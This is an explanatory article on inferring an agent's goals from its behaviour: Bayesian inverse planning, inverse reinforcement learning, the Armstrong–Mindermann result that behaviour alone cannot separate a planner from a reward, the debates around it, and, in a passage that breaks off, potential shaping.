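# Inferring an agent's goals from its behaviour: how built-in assumptions make it possible, affordable and reliable

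## What does it mean to infer an agent's goal from its behaviour?

Goal inference means working out what an agent is trying to achieve by observing what it does. The agent may be a person, an animal, a robot or a computer program. People make such inferences all day with little effort. *Action understanding as inverse planning* (Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum, 2009) introduces the problem with the example of a woman who is walking down a street, then pauses, turns and runs the other way. An onlooker might immediately think that she has changed her mind about where to go, or that she has just posted a letter and is rushing to her next errand. Her movements fit both explanations, so to choose between them the onlooker has to rely on assumptions about what people are likely to want and how they go about getting it.

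The formal study of the problem has roots in engineering and cognitive science. Rudolf Kalman posed it in 1964 as inverse optimal control, and Stuart Russell brought essentially the same problem into machine learning in 1998 as inverse reinforcement learning, or IRL (Bajgar, Tisnikar and colleagues, 2026, *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning*). Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward, a numerical score for what happens, and looks for behaviour that scores highly, whereas IRL starts from the behaviour and looks for the reward. In *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, Ng and Russell (2000) gave three algorithms for IRL and named two uses for it: teaching a machine a skill from skilled demonstrations, and finding out what a natural system is optimising.

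Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe (2005), in *Bayesian models of human action understanding*, proposed that people understand one another's actions by "inverse planning", in which an observer asks which goal would have led a planning agent to act as this one did. They based the proposal on an analogy with the idea that vision is computer graphics run backwards. They also drew on experiments in which infants watched a circle jump over an obstacle to reach another object. When the experimenters moved the obstacle out of the way, the infants looked longer if the circle still took its curved path than if it went straight, as though they had expected the efficient route.

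AI alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, uses goal inference both to learn what humans want and to learn what a trained AI system is pursuing. Human preferences often have to be inferred because writing them down by hand is infeasible. Russell proposed in 2019 that a beneficial machine's only objective should be to realise human preferences, that it should start out uncertain what they are, and that it should treat human behaviour as the ultimate evidence about them. Bajgar and colleagues regard inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) with explicit uncertainty as a way to put this into practice. A trained system's goals also have to be inferred, since they may differ from what its developers meant. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, find no established methodology for this.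 A system with the right goal may fail at a task because it lacks the ability, and a system with the wrong goals may behave well when good behaviour serves them. In one of their tests, a language model had to cross a small grid containing a key that opened nothing. It picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves went towards the key. The moves alone do not show whether the model was drawn to keys or had misunderstood the task.

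### States, rewards, policies and planners

Most formal work describes the agent's world as a Markov decision process, in which the agent acts step by step. The *state* is everything about the current situation that affects what can happen next. In Baker and colleagues' golf example, the state consists of the hole, the score, the stroke number and the position of the ball, and an action is a choice of club and shot. A *reward function* is a rule that gives each state or action a number, and it usually represents the agent's goal. Each stroke in golf has a reward of −1, so the player who takes the fewest strokes gets the most reward.

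A *policy* is a rule saying what the agent does, or with what probability, in each state. A *planner* is the procedure, including any mistakes and biases, that turns the agent's reward function into its policy. An observer sees only samples from the policy, which are the actions the agent takes in particular states, and cannot see the reward function or the planner.

An observer who only wanted to predict or imitate an agent could learn just its policy. Ramachandran and Amir (2007), in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, give the usual reason for also inferring the reward function, which is that it describes the task more briefly and carries over better to new situations. If a bridge on a commuter's route closes, for example, an observer who knows the commuter's destination can work out the detour, but a record of the commuter's past turns won't show it.

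The rule for reasoning from actions back to goals is Bayes' rule:

P(goal | actions) ∝ P(goal) × P(actions | goal)

P(goal) is the *prior*, the probability of the goal before the observer has seen anything. P(actions | goal) is the *likelihood*, the probability that an agent with that goal would have acted this way. The sign ∝ means "proportional to". The observer multiplies the prior by the likelihood for every candidate goal, then divides each product by the sum of these products so that the results add up to 1. The result is the *posterior over goals*.

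The likelihood has to come from an assumed planner. A perfectly rational planner is a poor choice, because a single misstep would have probability zero and would rule out the true goal for good. Most work therefore assumes a *Boltzmann-rational* agent, named after a distribution in statistical physics, which chooses better actions more often but not always:

P(action | state, goal) = exp(β Q\*(state, action)) / Σ exp(β Q\*(state, other action))

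The sum in the denominator runs over all the available actions. Q\*, the value of an action, is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes that action now and acts optimally afterwards. β sets how reliably the agent picks the best action. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect rationality. β has meaning only relative to the scale of the rewards, since doubling every reward and halving β leaves the behaviour unchanged. Ramachandran and Amir used this likelihood in 2007, and Bajgar and colleagues still call it standard.

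Ramachandran and Amir assume that the agent is trying to maximise its reward, is not experimenting, and keeps the same policy throughout. This lets them calculate the probability of a series of actions by multiplying the probabilities of the individual actions. The assumption does not hold for an agent that is still learning about its environment.

### Two goals in a corridor

An agent stands in a long corridor, with goal A ten steps to its left and goal B ten steps to its right. It can only step left or right. Each step gives a reward of −1 until the agent reaches its goal, and β = 1.

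Suppose the goal is A and each step has a reward of −1. A step to the left leaves nine more, so its value is −10. A step to the right leaves eleven more, so its value is −12. The Boltzmann rule gives the left step a probability of e⁻¹⁰ / (e⁻¹⁰ + e⁻¹²), which is 0.881. If the goal is B, the values swap and the left step has a probability of 0.119. A left step is therefore 0.881 / 0.119 = e² ≈ 7.39 times as probable under A as under B, so observing one multiplies the odds in favour of A by 7.39. The two directions differ in value by 2 at every point between the goals, so each further left step also multiplies the odds by 7.39, and each right step divides them by 7.39.

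An observer who begins with no preference between the goals becomes confident quickly. One who begins by giving A only 1 chance in 100 takes longer:

| Steps to the left | Odds for A multiplied by | Probability of A, prior 1 in 2 | Probability of A, prior 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.500 | 0.010 |
| 1 | 7.39 | 0.881 | 0.069 |
| 2 | 54.6 | 0.982 | 0.355 |
| 3 | 403 | 0.998 | 0.803 |
| 4 | 2,981 | 0.9997 | 0.968 |

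After two steps, both observers have seen the same behaviour, but one is nearly certain of A and the other still thinks B is more likely.

The assumed planner matters as much as the prior. If β is 0.1 instead of 1, each left step multiplies the odds by only e^0.2 ≈ 1.22. The whole ten-step walk to A then multiplies them by e², the same factor as a single step when β is 1.

### Where the assumptions enter

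An *inductive bias* is whatever makes a learner prefer some explanations over others that fit the data equally well. The computer scientist Tom Mitchell defined bias in 1980 as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" other than consistency with the training examples (quoted in *Deep Learning in Astrophysics*, 2025). He also proved that a learner without such a bias can do no better than memorise the examples. In goal inference, biases enter through the prior over goals, the planner, the description of the task and, if the learner is a neural network, its architecture.

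Ramachandran and Amir suggest choosing the prior over goals to suit the problem. If most states probably matter little to the agent, the prior should concentrate rewards near zero. If the task is to reach a few special places, it should favour rewards near the extremes. A method can also have a prior that nobody chose as a prior. They proved that, when the demonstrator is optimal and its whole policy is known, Ng and Russell's algorithm returns the most probable reward function under a particular prior that concentrates rewards near zero.

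In 2009, Baker and colleagues measured how much the goal prior affects a model's fit to human judgment. Sixteen people watched animated agents move through simple mazes with three marked goals and rated how likely each goal was. A model that allowed only one fixed goal per agent correlated with their ratings at 0.82. With a prior that let the goal change along the way, the correlation was 0.97. The fixed-goal model could explain a detour only as noise, so it fitted best at a β of 0.5, which implies more erratic agents than the 2.0 that fitted best with changing goals. This experiment was a fairly easy test, though, because a crude rule based only on the agent's last move reached 0.96. A second group saw the whole path and then judged what the agent's goal had been at an earlier point. Here the gap between the models widened, with correlations of 0.57 for the fixed goal and 0.95 for changing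 goals.

A prior can make a goal improbable or exclude it altogether. In the corridor, three steps are enough to overcome a prior of 1 in 100, but no number of steps can overcome a prior of zero, because zero times anything is zero. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, makes the same distinction for machine learning in general, between biases that restrict the set of hypotheses and "soft" biases that only rank them. Wilson argues for soft biases that keep every hypothesis that could be true and prefer the simpler ones. Goal inference needs some preference like this, because a sufficiently elaborate goal, such as visiting each spot the agent passed through, fits any path perfectly.

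Boltzmann rationality is one choice of planner, and *Walking the Values in Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) mentions models of irrational agents as alternatives. Boltzmann-rational models also differ from one another. Q\* values an action by assuming that the agent will act optimally afterwards, whereas the 2005 model of Baker, Tenenbaum and Saxe assumes that the agent will keep making mistakes. An agent that expects to make mistakes also expects a wrong step to take longer to undo, so it is more likely to step the right way. In a long corridor with β = 1, this raises the probability of a correct step from 0.881 to about 0.917, and each left step then multiplies the odds by about 11 instead of 7.39.

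The observer also has to assume which actions are open to the agent, how much effort they take and how the surroundings are laid out. In Baker and colleagues' mazes, some agents walked around the end of a wall. When the wall was solid, this path was as good a way to goal B as to goal A, and people rated the two goals about equally likely. When the wall had a gap in it, the same path made B less likely, because an agent heading for B would have gone through the gap. An observer with an outdated map that didn't show the gap would wrongly rate the two goals about equally likely, even with a correct record of the agent's movements.

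Some systems contain no explicit prior or planner. A theory-of-mind network, for instance, is a neural network trained to predict what agents will do from what they have done before. Its architecture, meaning how its parts connect, and its training determine which explanations it favours. Battaglia, Hamrick and colleagues (2018), in *Relational inductive biases, deep learning, and graph networks*, point out that such assumptions need not be explicit. A convolutional network, the usual design for images, treats nearby pixels as related and applies the same rule everywhere in the picture, whether or not its users state this assumption. Biases of this kind often let a system learn from less data but make it less flexible, and Battaglia and colleagues warn that a bias which does not match the problem can make performance worse.

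### Can it be known, can it be computed, and how much must one see?

Writers on goal inference often run together three questions that have separate answers.

A goal is identifiable if observing unlimited behaviour would determine it. If the corridor has a third possible goal, C, fifteen steps to the left, then every step the agent takes before reaching A is exactly as probable under C as under A, so the ratio of the two goals' probabilities stays at its prior value. More recordings of that stretch would not help, but a single recording of what the agent does on arriving at A would help a great deal. Ng and Russell called the general problem degeneracy, meaning that a large set of reward functions makes the same policy optimal. For example, a reward of zero everywhere makes every policy optimal. Ramachandran and Amir give a less trivial case, in which an agent keeps returning to a state from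 which it moves at random to one of three states, including the one it is already in. Its choices look the same whichever of the three it values. The planner adds further ambiguity, because an agent that wants B but reliably prefers the worse action would also step left with probability 0.881.

*Is the posterior tractable?* A problem is tractable if the computation it requires stays feasible as the problem grows. Bayes' rule needs a likelihood for every candidate goal, and each likelihood requires solving the agent's planning problem for that goal. This is easy for two goals in a corridor. Baker and colleagues' mazes were 17 squares by 9 with three marked goals. Allowing the agent one stop at any square on the way raises the number of candidates from three to more than 400, and allowing two stops in order raises it to roughly 70,000. Bajgar and colleagues call the need to plan repeatedly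 "a notorious obstacle" in IRL, and their method avoids it by estimating the values of actions first and deriving the rewards from those. Behaviour can fully determine a goal even when inferring that goal would take too much computation.

The *sample complexity* is the number of observations needed to reach a given accuracy and confidence. In the corridor, an observer with an even prior needs to see two steps to become 95% sure of A, while an observer who gives A a prior of 1 in 100 needs to see four. Both can reach that confidence, and the arithmetic is trivial for both, so the two priors differ only in how much behaviour they require.

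An assumption can help with one of these and hurt another. In their third experiment, Baker and colleagues showed people several paths by the same agent, some of which bent towards an unmarked spot, and asked which route it would take from a new starting point. The predictions of a model restricted to a single final goal had a correlation of −0.03 with people's answers, compared with 0.96 for a model that allowed one intermediate stop. Allowing a stop let the model represent what people thought the agent was doing, but it also multiplied the candidate goals to check. Because the more complicated goals started with lower prior probabilities, people became surer of the stop, and the probability the model gave it rose, as more paths bent towards the same place.

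## Can goals be inferred without assuming how the agent plans?

In *The easy goal inference problem is still hard* (2015), the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano imagined an observer with unlimited computing power and a lookup table that lists a person's response to every possible sequence of observations. More data or faster algorithms would not help this observer, so the only question left is whether the behaviour determines the goal. Christiano asked for "any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that human wants", and he considered even this easy version of the problem wide open.

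However, the table does not mark which actions are mistakes. In the corridor, it would not show whether the agent wants A and occasionally slips, or wants B and usually gets it wrong. A system that only had to imitate the agent could ignore the difference, but Christiano was thinking of systems that should make better decisions than the people they learn from. A perfectly accurate model of a person reproduces that person's mistakes, so to avoid them such a system also needs a model of the mistakes. Christiano therefore called this second model "the main affair".

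He thought that simple error models, such as random noise added to good choices, work well enough in narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but doubted that they would work for designing a city or running a company. Human decisions come from many interacting processes shaped by evolution, and the most likely principled answer to what the brain is optimising may be "reproductive success", which is not the goal the observer wants to infer. Gorman and Armstrong (2022), in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities*, warn that an AI system trained on human behaviour could do harm by mistaking people's irrationalities for their values and optimising for them.

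### Every goal fits every behaviour

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) formalises the difficulty. It describes an agent as a pair (p, R), where the planner p turns the reward function R into the policy π, so p(R) = π. As in Christiano's version, the observer knows the whole policy and the environment, and has to infer the pair. A pair is *compatible* with the behaviour if it produces exactly that policy.

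Their Theorem 1 states that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner p such that p(R) = π. To prove this, let p be the planner that outputs π whatever reward function it receives. An agent that always walks left down the corridor may therefore want A, B or anything else, because for each goal there is a planner that outputs walking left. The theorem also states that any planner that can produce π does so for at least one reward function. The behaviour therefore rules out no reward functions, and only those planners that could never produce it.

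The same gap appears in Bayes' rule. When the planner is unknown, the likelihood of a goal is a sum over all the planners the agent might have:

P(actions | goal) = Σ P(actions | goal, planner) × P(planner)

This sum can't be computed without P(planner), a prior over planners. The corridor calculation didn't need one because the agent was assumed to be Boltzmann-rational with β = 1.

Some ambiguity about the agent's goals remains even when the observer knows the planner. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, call this one of the central difficulties of inverse reinforcement learning. Some of the ambiguity is harmless. For example, doubling every reward doesn't change the agent's preferences. If the agent is optimal, an observer can remove much of the rest by watching it in many different environments.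 Armstrong and Mindermann point out that this may not work when the planner is unknown, because a planner that ignores its reward function can match the agent's behaviour in every new environment too.

They also consider how much harm the ambiguity could do to someone who acts on a guess. The *regret* of a policy is the difference between the reward that the best policy would have earned and the reward that this one earns. They apply a result that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved in 2017 for a related problem. For any policy π that a helper might follow,

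max over R of Regret(π, R) ≥ ½ × max over π′ and R of Regret(π′, R)

Whatever the helper does, some reward function makes its regret at least half of the worst regret possible, because every reward function R has an opposite, −R. Whatever the helper gains under one it loses under the other, so its regrets under the two add up to the gap between the best and worst outcomes. At least one of them must therefore be half of that gap or more. Suppose a robot has to deliver a parcel to one end of a corridor, and its owner gets +1 if the robot goes to the correct end, −1 if it goes to the wrong end and 0 if it stays where it is. Going to the wrong end has a regret of 2. If the robot has no idea which end is correct, its safest option is to stay where it is, which has a regret of 1 whichever end is correct.

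### Degenerate pairs and the sign flip

Theorem 1 allows any reward function at all, but three compatible pairs matter most for what follows. Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate. They reproduce the behaviour perfectly and reveal nothing useful about what the agent wants. Two of them use a reward function built from the policy itself, which gives 1 for doing what the agent does in each state and 0 for doing anything else. For an agent that always steps left, the three pairs are:

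| Planner | Reward function | What the agent supposedly wants |
|---|---|---|
| Indifferent: steps left whatever the reward | 0 for everything | Nothing |
| Greedy: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for a left step, 0 for a right step | To step left, for its own sake |
| Anti-greedy: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for a left step, 0 for a right step | To avoid stepping left, though it always does |

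The anti-greedy pair is the greedy pair with both signs reversed. The same reversal can turn a sensible explanation into another that predicts the same behaviour. In the corridor, an agent with goal B values a left step at −12 and a right step at −10. If its β is −1, so that it prefers worse actions to better ones, it steps left with probability e¹² / (e¹² + e¹⁰) = 0.881, the same as an agent with goal A and β = 1. The two agents behave identically at every point between the goals.

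The next table shows how this affects an observer who starts out considering the goals equally likely. In the first column of probabilities, the observer assumes that β is 1. In the second, the observer gives β = 1 and β = −1 equal chances, and in the third, the observer gives β = −1 a 1% chance.

| Steps to the left | P(A) if β = 1 | P(A) if β = 1 or −1, equal chances | P(A) if β = −1 has 1 chance in 100 |
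|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.500 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 1 | 0.881 | 0.500 | 0.873 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 0.500 | 0.972 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 0.500 | 0.990 |
| 10 | 0.999999998 | 0.500 | 0.990 |

An observer who considers the two planners equally likely learns nothing about the goal from the whole walk. An observer who starts by giving contrary agents a 1% probability soon becomes 99% sure of A but never gets any surer, because further left steps don't reduce that 1%.

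In this example, the observer could still learn from what the agent does at A, because an agent that wanted A would stop there, while an agent trying to do badly at reaching B would keep walking. Armstrong and Mindermann's general construction removes this clue. They define the negative of a planner, −p, as the planner that reverses the sign of any reward function it receives and then does what p would do. Given −R, −p changes it back to R and produces p(R), the original policy. The pair (−p, −R) therefore matches the agent's behaviour in every state, including A, although its reward function is the opposite of R.

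### Why preferring simple explanations does not settle it

Theorem 1 belongs to a family of "no free lunch" theorems, which show that a learner that makes no assumptions can't do better than chance. The usual remedy is Occam's razor, the rule of preferring simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference does not rule out a planner that ignores its reward, even though such a planner seems contrived.

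They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a full description of the object. A simplicity prior gives shorter programs more probability, typically halving it for each extra bit. The measure depends on the programming language. Someone could design a language in which the single symbol 0 stands for the correct planner and reward function and every other pair needs a very long program. Occam's razor would then pick the correct pair, but only because the designer had built the answer into the language.

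To exclude rigged languages, Armstrong and Mindermann consider four conversions. Three turn a compatible pair into one of the degenerate pairs, and the fourth reverses the signs of the pair's planner and reward function. A language is *c-reasonable* if none of these conversions lengthens the shortest program by more than c bits. They argue that c should be small in any sensible language, because each conversion takes only a few instructions. The greedy planner, for example, needs little more than a loop that compares the available actions and keeps the best one.

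In a c-reasonable language, the three degenerate pairs are all within c bits of the simplest compatible pair (Proposition 7). Running the simplest pair's planner on its reward function gives the policy. A few more instructions turn the policy into a degenerate pair, for instance by giving a reward of 1 to whatever the policy does and adding the greedy planner. These instructions add at most c bits.

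The same reasoning applies to flipping the signs of both the planner p and the reward R (Proposition 8). If (p, R) is compatible with the behaviour, then so is (−p, −R), and their complexities differ by at most c bits. Even if a simplicity prior led to a sensible explanation of someone's behaviour, an explanation that gave the person the opposite desires would be about as simple.

Other definitions of simplicity have similar problems. A definition could count running time as well as program length, since a short program can be very slow. The indifferent pair would still count as simple, because it takes no longer to run than the policy itself, and so would the other two if the planner can read the reward function's source code. Requiring only one part of the pair to be simple doesn't help, because a reward of zero everywhere is as simple as a reward function can be, and the greedy planner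 is about as simple as a planner can be. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three pairs, but it would allow mixtures that use the indifferent pair in some states and the greedy pair in others.

However, neither proposition implies that the sensible explanation loses. A difference within c bits can still mean a large difference in probability, because under a prior that halves with every added bit, a ten-bit advantage makes an explanation 1,024 times as probable. If the sensible pair were the simplest, Occam's razor might still identify it.

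### Is the sensible explanation more complex?

Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that a reasonable pair is much more complex than the simplest one, though they describe their arguments as mostly qualitative. They call a pair reasonable if it agrees with human judgments about rationality. Nobody can state precisely what that requires, and doing so would probably solve the problem.

They first argue that such a pair has to contain a lot of detail about human error. For example, people show anchoring bias when an irrelevant number shifts their estimate towards it. In one experiment, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they were willing to pay for goods. To capture how far each choice departs from what the person wants, the pair would have to include how strong this effect is, for whom, and why it seems stronger for chocolate than for wine.

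They also argue that the behaviour does not supply this detail, because people who see the same behaviour judge it differently. Researchers have found systematic differences between American and Indian explanations of the same acts. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky gave people a well-known puzzle about choosing between gambles, and the participants disagreed about which choice was rational. Some changed their minds after hearing arguments. Philosophers and economists have also looked for a simple rule that infers a person's preferences from their behaviour, but none has found one that others accept.

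An example from Armstrong's *Toy model of preference bias and extra information* shows how preferences and biases can contain more information than behaviour does. A person bids for chocolate in an auction designed so that bidding one's true valuation is the best strategy. Before each sale, the auctioneer mentions the number 60 or the number 0. For milk chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sweet", the person bids €50 after hearing 60 and €30 after hearing 0. For dark chocolate, which the auctioneer calls "sour", the bids are €40 and €20. Six explanations produce exactly these bids:

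| Biases | What the person wants |
|---|---|
| None | Milk chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a price near the number just heard |
| Anchoring | Milk chocolate |
| Swayed by pleasant words | Dark chocolate, and the pleasure of naming a price near the number just heard |
| Anchoring, and swayed by pleasant words | Dark chocolate |
| None | Dark chocolate, a pleasant description of it, and the pleasure of naming a price near the number just heard |
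| Anchoring | Dark chocolate, and a pleasant description of it |

A friend buying this person a present would need to know which of the six explanations is right. The bids do not contain the roughly 2.6 bits of information (log₂ 6) needed to choose among them.

Another experiment can't by itself show whether the bidder has an anchoring bias or enjoys naming prices near the number the auctioneer mentions. If the bidder could choose that number, someone who enjoyed naming nearby prices should choose 0 and pay less, while someone who knew about the anchoring bias might choose their own valuation to cancel it out. But Armstrong argues that an observer could also explain the second choice by attributing another taste to a fully rational bidder. People find this far-fetched because they already assume that bidders want to keep their money and don't have strange tastes about numbers. Those assumptions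 may well be true, but a machine that starts without them can't learn them from the experiment.

The alignment researcher Daniel Kokotajlo accepts that the degenerate pairs are simple but disputes the conjecture. He says the arguments for it show that the sensible pair is complex, but not that it is more complex than the simplest way of generating the behaviour, which the conjecture requires. Human behaviour is itself very complex, and the shortest program for it may work by applying a person's real planner to their real reward function. A degenerate pair would then contain the sensible pair inside its copy of the policy, plus a few extra instructions, so a search that began with the shortest programs would find the sensible pair first. Kokotajlo calls this the Occam Sufficiency Hypothesis. He doesn't believe it, and suspects that the simplest account of the brain will have many parts that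 don't divide neatly into a planner and a reward function. But he argues that Armstrong and Mindermann have not ruled it out.

He supports this with an analogy to physics, where scientists look for laws and starting conditions that together produce everything they observe. Scientists could also construct degenerate pairs of laws and conditions, but few people conclude from this that Occam's razor is useless there.

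Armstrong answered in the comments that the analogy fails because physicists want to predict events. The equivalent here is predicting what a person will do, and he said the razor works well for that, but splitting the behaviour into preferences and rationality is a further step. He also argued more directly from complexity. One can use a sensible pair to calculate how biased a person's choice is in every situation, so the program for the pair must contain enough information for both the behaviour and this long list of biases, whereas a degenerate pair needs only the behaviour because its list of biases is trivial. Kokotajlo replied that this argument assumes its conclusion, because if the hypothesis is true, the program for the behaviour already contains the biases. Armstrong agreed that there might be a simple way to get the biases from the behaviour, but he counted the failure to find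 one so far as evidence against it.

Neither of them can settle this by calculation, because no algorithm can compute Kolmogorov complexity in general. Kokotajlo's criticism of the proof seems right, since a list of biases adds little length to a program that already has to compute them. But his hypothesis is a strong claim about how brains produce behaviour, and the failed searches are at least weak evidence against it.

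They also disagreed about the sign flip. Kokotajlo argued that if two cancelling sign changes could defeat Occam's razor here, they could defeat it everywhere, since anyone can add a pointless double negative to any theory. In physics, though, the double negative leaves the theory's predictions unchanged. An AI system that infers someone's goals will act on the reward function without the planner, so the two signs no longer cancel. The correct sign also isn't necessarily the simpler one. Engineers often write planners that minimise a cost instead of maximising a reward, and these programs are no longer than the other kind. If the shortest program for a person's behaviour minimised a cost, an observer who mistook that cost for a reward would get every preference backwards.

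### Requiring a goal to be simpler than the behaviour it explains

A different reply accepts that degenerate pairs are simple and adds a stricter test of what counts as an explanation. Kosoy (2023), in *The learning theoretic agenda status 2023*, disputes Armstrong and Mindermann's conclusion that behaviour alone cannot reveal a goal. The proposal scores every candidate utility function U, which assigns a number to a whole history of actions and observations:

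score(U) = K(π′) − K(U)

K is Kolmogorov complexity, and π′ is the simplest policy that achieves U at least as well as the observed policy, given fixed beliefs about the environment. The agent's likely goals are those with the highest scores. A goal scores highly if it is short to describe but hard to achieve that well, so it has to be much simpler than the behaviour to count as explaining it.

For example, suppose a chess player's policy takes 10,000 bits to describe, the goal of winning takes 500, and the shortest policy that plays as well takes 8,000. The goal of winning then scores 8,000 − 500 = 7,500. A reward for making exactly the moves that the player makes takes about 10,000 bits to describe, and so does the simplest policy that earns it in full, so the greedy pair's reward scores about 0. A reward of zero everywhere also scores about 0, because even the shortest policy does as well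 at it as any other.

The goal of losing at chess is a harder test, because it is the negated version of a sensible goal. It takes about 500 bits to describe, just like winning, so a rule based only on simplicity would not exclude it. But the player is very bad at losing, and a 50-bit policy of always making the first legal move would lose at least as often, so the goal scores 50 − 500, or −450. Kosoy's criterion therefore excludes the negated reward, but it does so by requiring the agent to be good at achieving its goal, which is the same kind of assumption about the planner as β > 0 in the corridor.

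Assuming competence is reasonable for a chess player, but it doesn't distinguish mild biases from tastes. If the anchoring habit takes 100 bits to describe, treating it as a taste adds about 100 bits to the bidder's goal and about 100 bits to the simplest policy that fully satisfies that goal. The two changes roughly cancel, so the biased bidder and the bidder with unusual tastes get similar scores.

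Kosoy acknowledges other limits. A commenter noted that a very capable agent could score low, because explicit planning programs are short. A chess program that searched every line of play to the end would play perfectly, given enough time, and would need far fewer than the 8,000 bits supposed above. Kosoy agreed, and expects a realistic version of the measure to count computing time as well as program length. The article also conjectured that if an ideal agent's policy is optimal for two utility functions, they must be essentially the same. Kosoy later called this "obviously false" as stated, because if the agent never takes an action, the utility of whatever would follow it can change without affecting the agent's behaviour, though a weaker version might hold.

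The last limit raises Christiano's problem again. Kosoy expects the inference to be exact only as an agent approaches perfect performance, and nobody can improve on an agent that is already perfect. For any less capable agent, errors in the inferred goal might cancel out the benefit of pursuing it more effectively. Kosoy proposes giving the helper some other advantage, such as the ability to run computations that the person can't.

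Other proposals introduce assumptions about competence in different ways. *Measuring goal-directedness* (2024) describes a method by Orseau and colleagues that combines a simplicity prior over goals with a fixed planner, which takes the best action except when it occasionally acts at random. *Measuring intelligence and reverse engineering goals* suggests first judging competence by how well an agent secures things that are useful for almost any goal, such as energy. An observer would then compare equally competent agents and look for differences in what they do. For example, a machine built to make paperclips and one built to make staples would gather energy in much the same way but use it to make different products.

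### Normative assumptions

Armstrong and Mindermann use the term *normative assumptions* for the beliefs an observer must add to behaviour to infer preferences. These beliefs concern which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour. They compare the need for such assumptions to David Hume's argument that a description of how things are cannot by itself establish how things ought to be.

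Some of these assumptions are very small. Armstrong estimates that two bits of information would exclude all three degenerate pairs. But the next simplest explanations would be almost as bad, and excluding all of those too would take as much information as describing the correct pair. Kosoy is more optimistic about human irrationality, because people who learn that they have been behaving irrationally tend to change their behaviour, which suggests that they never wanted the irrational part. Using this as a test is itself a normative assumption, since it treats people's choices after learning about a bias as a better guide to their preferences than their earlier choices.

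Researchers need not write out all the assumptions by hand. Some try to learn the planner from data, starting close to Boltzmann rationality. In *Preferences and biases, the information argument*, Armstrong suggests that an AI system that already understood human concepts might only need to be told to read a body of psychology research and treat it as roughly true. When a reader asked whether this would produce the right assumptions, he said it would not, but he expected it to come much closer than other approaches.

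Another source of information is the process that produces the behaviour. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine Alice playing poker against Bob with a hand that only four tens can beat. She calls rather than folding. She may want Bob's money and think he is very unlikely to have four tens, given the odds. Or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win, and have concluded from his confidence that he has them. In this situation the two reward functions are exact opposites, yet both lead her to call. An observer who could see that her decision depended on an estimate based on the cards, and not on Bob's manner, would have evidence that she wants the money. But the observer would still have to assume that the part of her mind that appears to make this estimate really does so.

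Asking people what they want also requires assumptions. Christiano's lookup table already includes what the person would say in reply to any question. "I was trying to get to A" is evidence that A was the goal only if the speaker usually tells the truth and knows what they want, and both are assumptions about how goals lead to behaviour.

Yet people constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree with one another. In *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance*, Armstrong calls this taking a "preference stance", which means treating something as having preferences without assuming that it pursues them rationally. He compares it with the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which means predicting what a thing will do by treating it as a rational agent. Theorem 1 applies to human observers as well as machines, so two people who had only the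 behaviour to go on would have no reason to settle on the same preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from watching behaviour. People do not share all of their assumptions, as the American and Indian explanations of the same acts show. The problem is easy to overlook partly because, to people who share these assumptions, the preferences they read into behaviour seem to be plainly there.

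## What does assuming a model of planning settle, and what if the model is wrong?

Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who knows nothing about an agent's planner cannot rule out any reward function. But if the observer assumes that an agent in the corridor is optimal and sees it walk left, they can rule out every reward function that would have made walking right the better choice. The reward functions compatible with the observed behaviour under the assumed planner form the *feasible reward set*.

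For an optimal agent, Ng and Russell worked out in 2000 what this set looks like. In every state, the action the agent takes must be worth at least as much as each alternative:

Q(state, action taken) ≥ Q(state, other action)

Here Q is the total reward the agent can expect if it takes the action once and then follows its observed policy. When the policy and environment are known, each Q is a weighted sum of the rewards. Every condition is therefore a linear inequality, and a computer can handle thousands of them. Any average of two feasible reward functions is also feasible.

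The set always contains more than one reward function. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) gives three reasons. First, a reward of zero everywhere always satisfies the inequalities. Second, multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, or adding the same constant to each, does not change what the agent should do. Third, the agent may never have faced a choice that would distinguish two truly different reward functions.

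Amin and Singh treat the scale of the rewards, and any constant added to them, as a choice of units. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states express the same preferences as 0, ⅓, ⅔ and 1. This is true in their setting, where the agent acts forever. In the corridor, however, reaching A ends the task, so adding a constant can change which behaviour is best. Adding 2 to the usual reward of −1 per step would give the agent +1 for every step it delayed.

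Assuming a Boltzmann-rational planner rules out more reward functions. An agent with a reward of zero everywhere would choose at random, so a steady walk to the left is evidence against that reward. The strength of the agent's preference for the left step also shows how large the rewards are, but only if the observer knows β.

### Potential shaping

A less obvious ambiguity remains even when the observer knows β. Andrew Ng, Daishi Harada and Stuart Russell described it in 1999 as a way to speed up reinforcement learning without changing which behaviour is best. *Potential shaping* replaces a reward function R with

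R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where the agent takes action a in state s and arrives in state s′. The potential Φ can be any rule that gives each state a number. The discount factor γ is the fraction of its value that a reward keeps when it comes one step later, so γ = 1 means that the agent does not mind waiting.

Suppose the corridor runs 20 steps from A to a closed far end, the task ends only at A, and γ = 1. The original reward is −1 per step. Let Φ be twice the distance from A. A step away from A raises Φ by 2, so its reward becomes −1 + 2 = +1. A step towards A lowers Φ by 2, so its reward becomes −1 − 2 = −3. The table gives the total reward for several walks by an agent that starts five steps from A.

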